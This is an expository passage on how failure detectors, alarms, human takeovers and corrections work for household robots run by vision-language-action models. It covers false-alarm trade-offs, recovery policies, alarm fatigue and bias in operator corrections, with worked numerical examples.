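Calibration becomes less reliable in unfamiliar places. *MOON* (2026), a method for robots that follow spoken or written directions through buildings, set its alarm threshold for 10% false alarms in its training scenes. In new scenes, the false alarm rate was 13.0%, and 43.7% of failures never triggered an alarm.

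*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares SAFE for such changes by adding clutter to the scene, rewording the instruction and running the robot again. It uses these extra attempts to train and calibrate the detector. SAFECAST's failure scores separated failed attempts from successful ones better than SAFE's did, both in simulation and on a real arm. The paper also reports F1 scores, which are high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The table gives the F1 scores for the real arm.

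| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| An alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra attempts helped with both models. But more than half of all attempts in these tests failed, so an alarm that always goes off gets a high F1 score. With π0, such an alarm beat both detectors, though it would be useless in a home because it would stop every task. The detectors' scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds, so a detector with a well-chosen threshold could do better.

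Detectors can also complement each other. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines an accurate signal with one that reacts earlier but makes more mistakes. The earlier signal is better at catching a robot that keeps repeating the same failed movement, and only the combination worked reliably across tasks.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm is useful only if some action can still help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at regular points during 1,562 attempts and restarted from those points 128,340 times. It counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

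In one group of 66 failures, 14 had a moment from which the robot could recover by carrying on. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of anything it holds and pulls back, the number rose to 34. In other conditions the same script made success less likely, so an alarm system needs a response that suits the fault.

Stopping and starting again is the simplest response. It saves the time that a doomed attempt would have wasted, but a false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which the two effects cancel out:

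$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C}$$

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail and *d* is the share of failures the detector catches. *T<sub>f</sub>* − *t<sub>d</sub>* is the number of steps an alarm saves, and *c* is the cost of a step, measured in resets. Δ is the cost of one reset minus the cost of the steps a false alarm cuts short. *C* is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without an alarm system.

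In tests on two VLAs, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of good attempts before it did worse than never intervening. One real monitor, tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Conventional detection scores favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but resets per completed task favoured them in none of 15.

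These losses include time and resets, but not broken cups or burns. In the invented example below, a failed attempt wastes time worth half a reset, and a successful one takes time worth a quarter. The detector is ideal, and all alarms, true or false, come at the start. The last column adds damage worth 20 resets for every failure the alarm doesn't prevent.

| Attempts that fail | Affordable false alarms, time only | Affordable false alarms, with damage |
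|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 91% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 17% |

A better behaviour prior makes failures rarer, so a failure detector is less worth using unless it also raises fewer false alarms. But when failures cause serious damage, a household can still accept many unnecessary stops.

Acting on alarms helped MOON's navigating robots on balance. Of the attempts that triggered an alarm, 28.8% would have succeeded anyway, and MOON's recovery policy caused 44.7% of those to fail. It rescued 43.7% of the attempts that would have failed. Per 100 alarms, the policy rescued about 31 attempts and spoiled about 13.

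### Choosing among several candidates

A supervisor can also compare plans before the robot moves. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) presents FOREWARN, which draws several action plans from the robot's policy. A network called a *world model* predicts the result of each plan. A vision-language model, fine-tuned to interpret these predictions, then chooses a plan without itself having to predict how objects will move.

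How much this helps depends on both the prior and the chooser. If 30% of the transfers in the prior are careless and the robot draws five, at least one is careful 99.8% of the time, and a perfect chooser would then pick a careful one.

Choosers also make mistakes, and drawing more candidate plans magnifies the effect of whatever they prefer. Suppose a chooser picks the careful plan 77% of the time when given one careful and one careless plan, which is how often Gemini was right in the tests by Ni and colleagues when it expressed a preference. With two plans, the careless share falls from 30% to about 19%. If careless transfers are faster, a chooser that always picks the faster plan would instead raise the share to 51% with two plans and 83% with five.

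### What human takeover costs

A person can notice things that a detector's designers did not anticipate. Xia and colleagues rely on a person watching the robot constantly, which suits data collection, but a household gains little from a robot that somebody has to watch while it clears the table.

Alarms let one person supervise several robots, but many of the alarms will be false. Suppose the robots run a total of 200 skills a day, and a detector catches 56% of failures, as MOON's did, but also raises an alarm on 5% of successful runs. If 10% of runs fail, the person gets about 20 alarms a day, of which 55% are real. If better training cuts the failure rate to 1%, the person still gets about 11 alarms a day, but only about one is real. The person then has good reason to expect each alarm to be false and may respond more slowly.

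Automatic safeguards can reduce the demand on people. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which a model reasons about safety before acting, and low-level systems such as collision avoidance step in when necessary. Collision avoidance works without waiting for a person to react, but it won't detect that a cup is tilting.

### Bias in the corrections

After a person takes over from the robot, developers can add the correction to the training data, as in action preference optimisation. But people step in only where they notice trouble, so the corrections are a biased sample of the robot's faults.

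Suppose a robot makes 1,000 cup transfers, 300 of them careless, and the operator interrupts 100 of the careless ones. If the developers treat the other 900 as approved, 22% of the approved transfers (200 of 900) will be careless. The missed faults probably have something in common. They may occur behind the open fridge door, where the operator can't see them, or they may be habits the operator shares.

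Giving corrections extra weight in training amplifies the operator's habits, so someone who takes over in a hurry to save a cup may teach the robot to hurry. Xia and colleagues reserve a quarter of each training batch for corrections. If corrections were only 2% of the recorded actions, each one would count 12.5 times as much as it would under uniform sampling.

Alarms can further limit which faults people see and correct. If people look at the robot only when a detector goes off, they won't correct the faults it misses. Retraining the VLA also changes the internal features that SAFE reads, so developers would probably have to recalibrate the alarm after every update.

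Checking a random sample of uninterrupted runs can reveal much of what the corrections leave out. In the example, a random sample of 60 of the 900 uninterrupted transfers would include about 13 careless ones. If reviewers found none in a sample of that size, they could be 95% confident that the careless share was below about 5%. As with preference labels, the reviewers should include people other than the one who supplied the data. Developers could also treat uninterrupted runs as unlabelled, as Zhang and Guo do with skills that ended safely.

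### Combining supervision with a better prior

Supervision catches individual faults, while aligning the prior changes how often they arise. If the supervisor's misses are unrelated to the faults that training removes, the two effects multiply. A supervisor that catches 56% of careless transfers cuts a 30% rate to about 13%. In the earlier example, preference weighting alone cut the rate to about 2%, and adding the same supervisor would reduce it to 0.9%.

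Adding a monitor helps less if it relies on the same judgements as the prior. A monitor trained on the labels that shaped the prior may detect only the obvious spills, which training has already made rare. The subtle tilts then pass both checks, and the rate stays close to 2%. Using different people or sensors for the monitor would make it less likely that both checks miss the same problems.

The experiments by Xia and colleagues provide some evidence that the two approaches reinforce each other. Training the robot on the takeovers made it succeed more often, and in simulation, repeated rounds of supervision and training improved it further. But the results don't show how much harm an operator would fail to prevent before and after training.

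The more practical approach depends partly on how often a fault occurs. A robot that carries 20 cups a day, 30% of them carelessly, would need six interruptions daily and would soon supply enough examples to correct the prior. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips provides few examples, and a test of 300 trials has only a 3% chance of revealing it. For such rare faults, a household depends more on safeguards that don't need earlier examples, such as stopping the robot when somebody comes too close.
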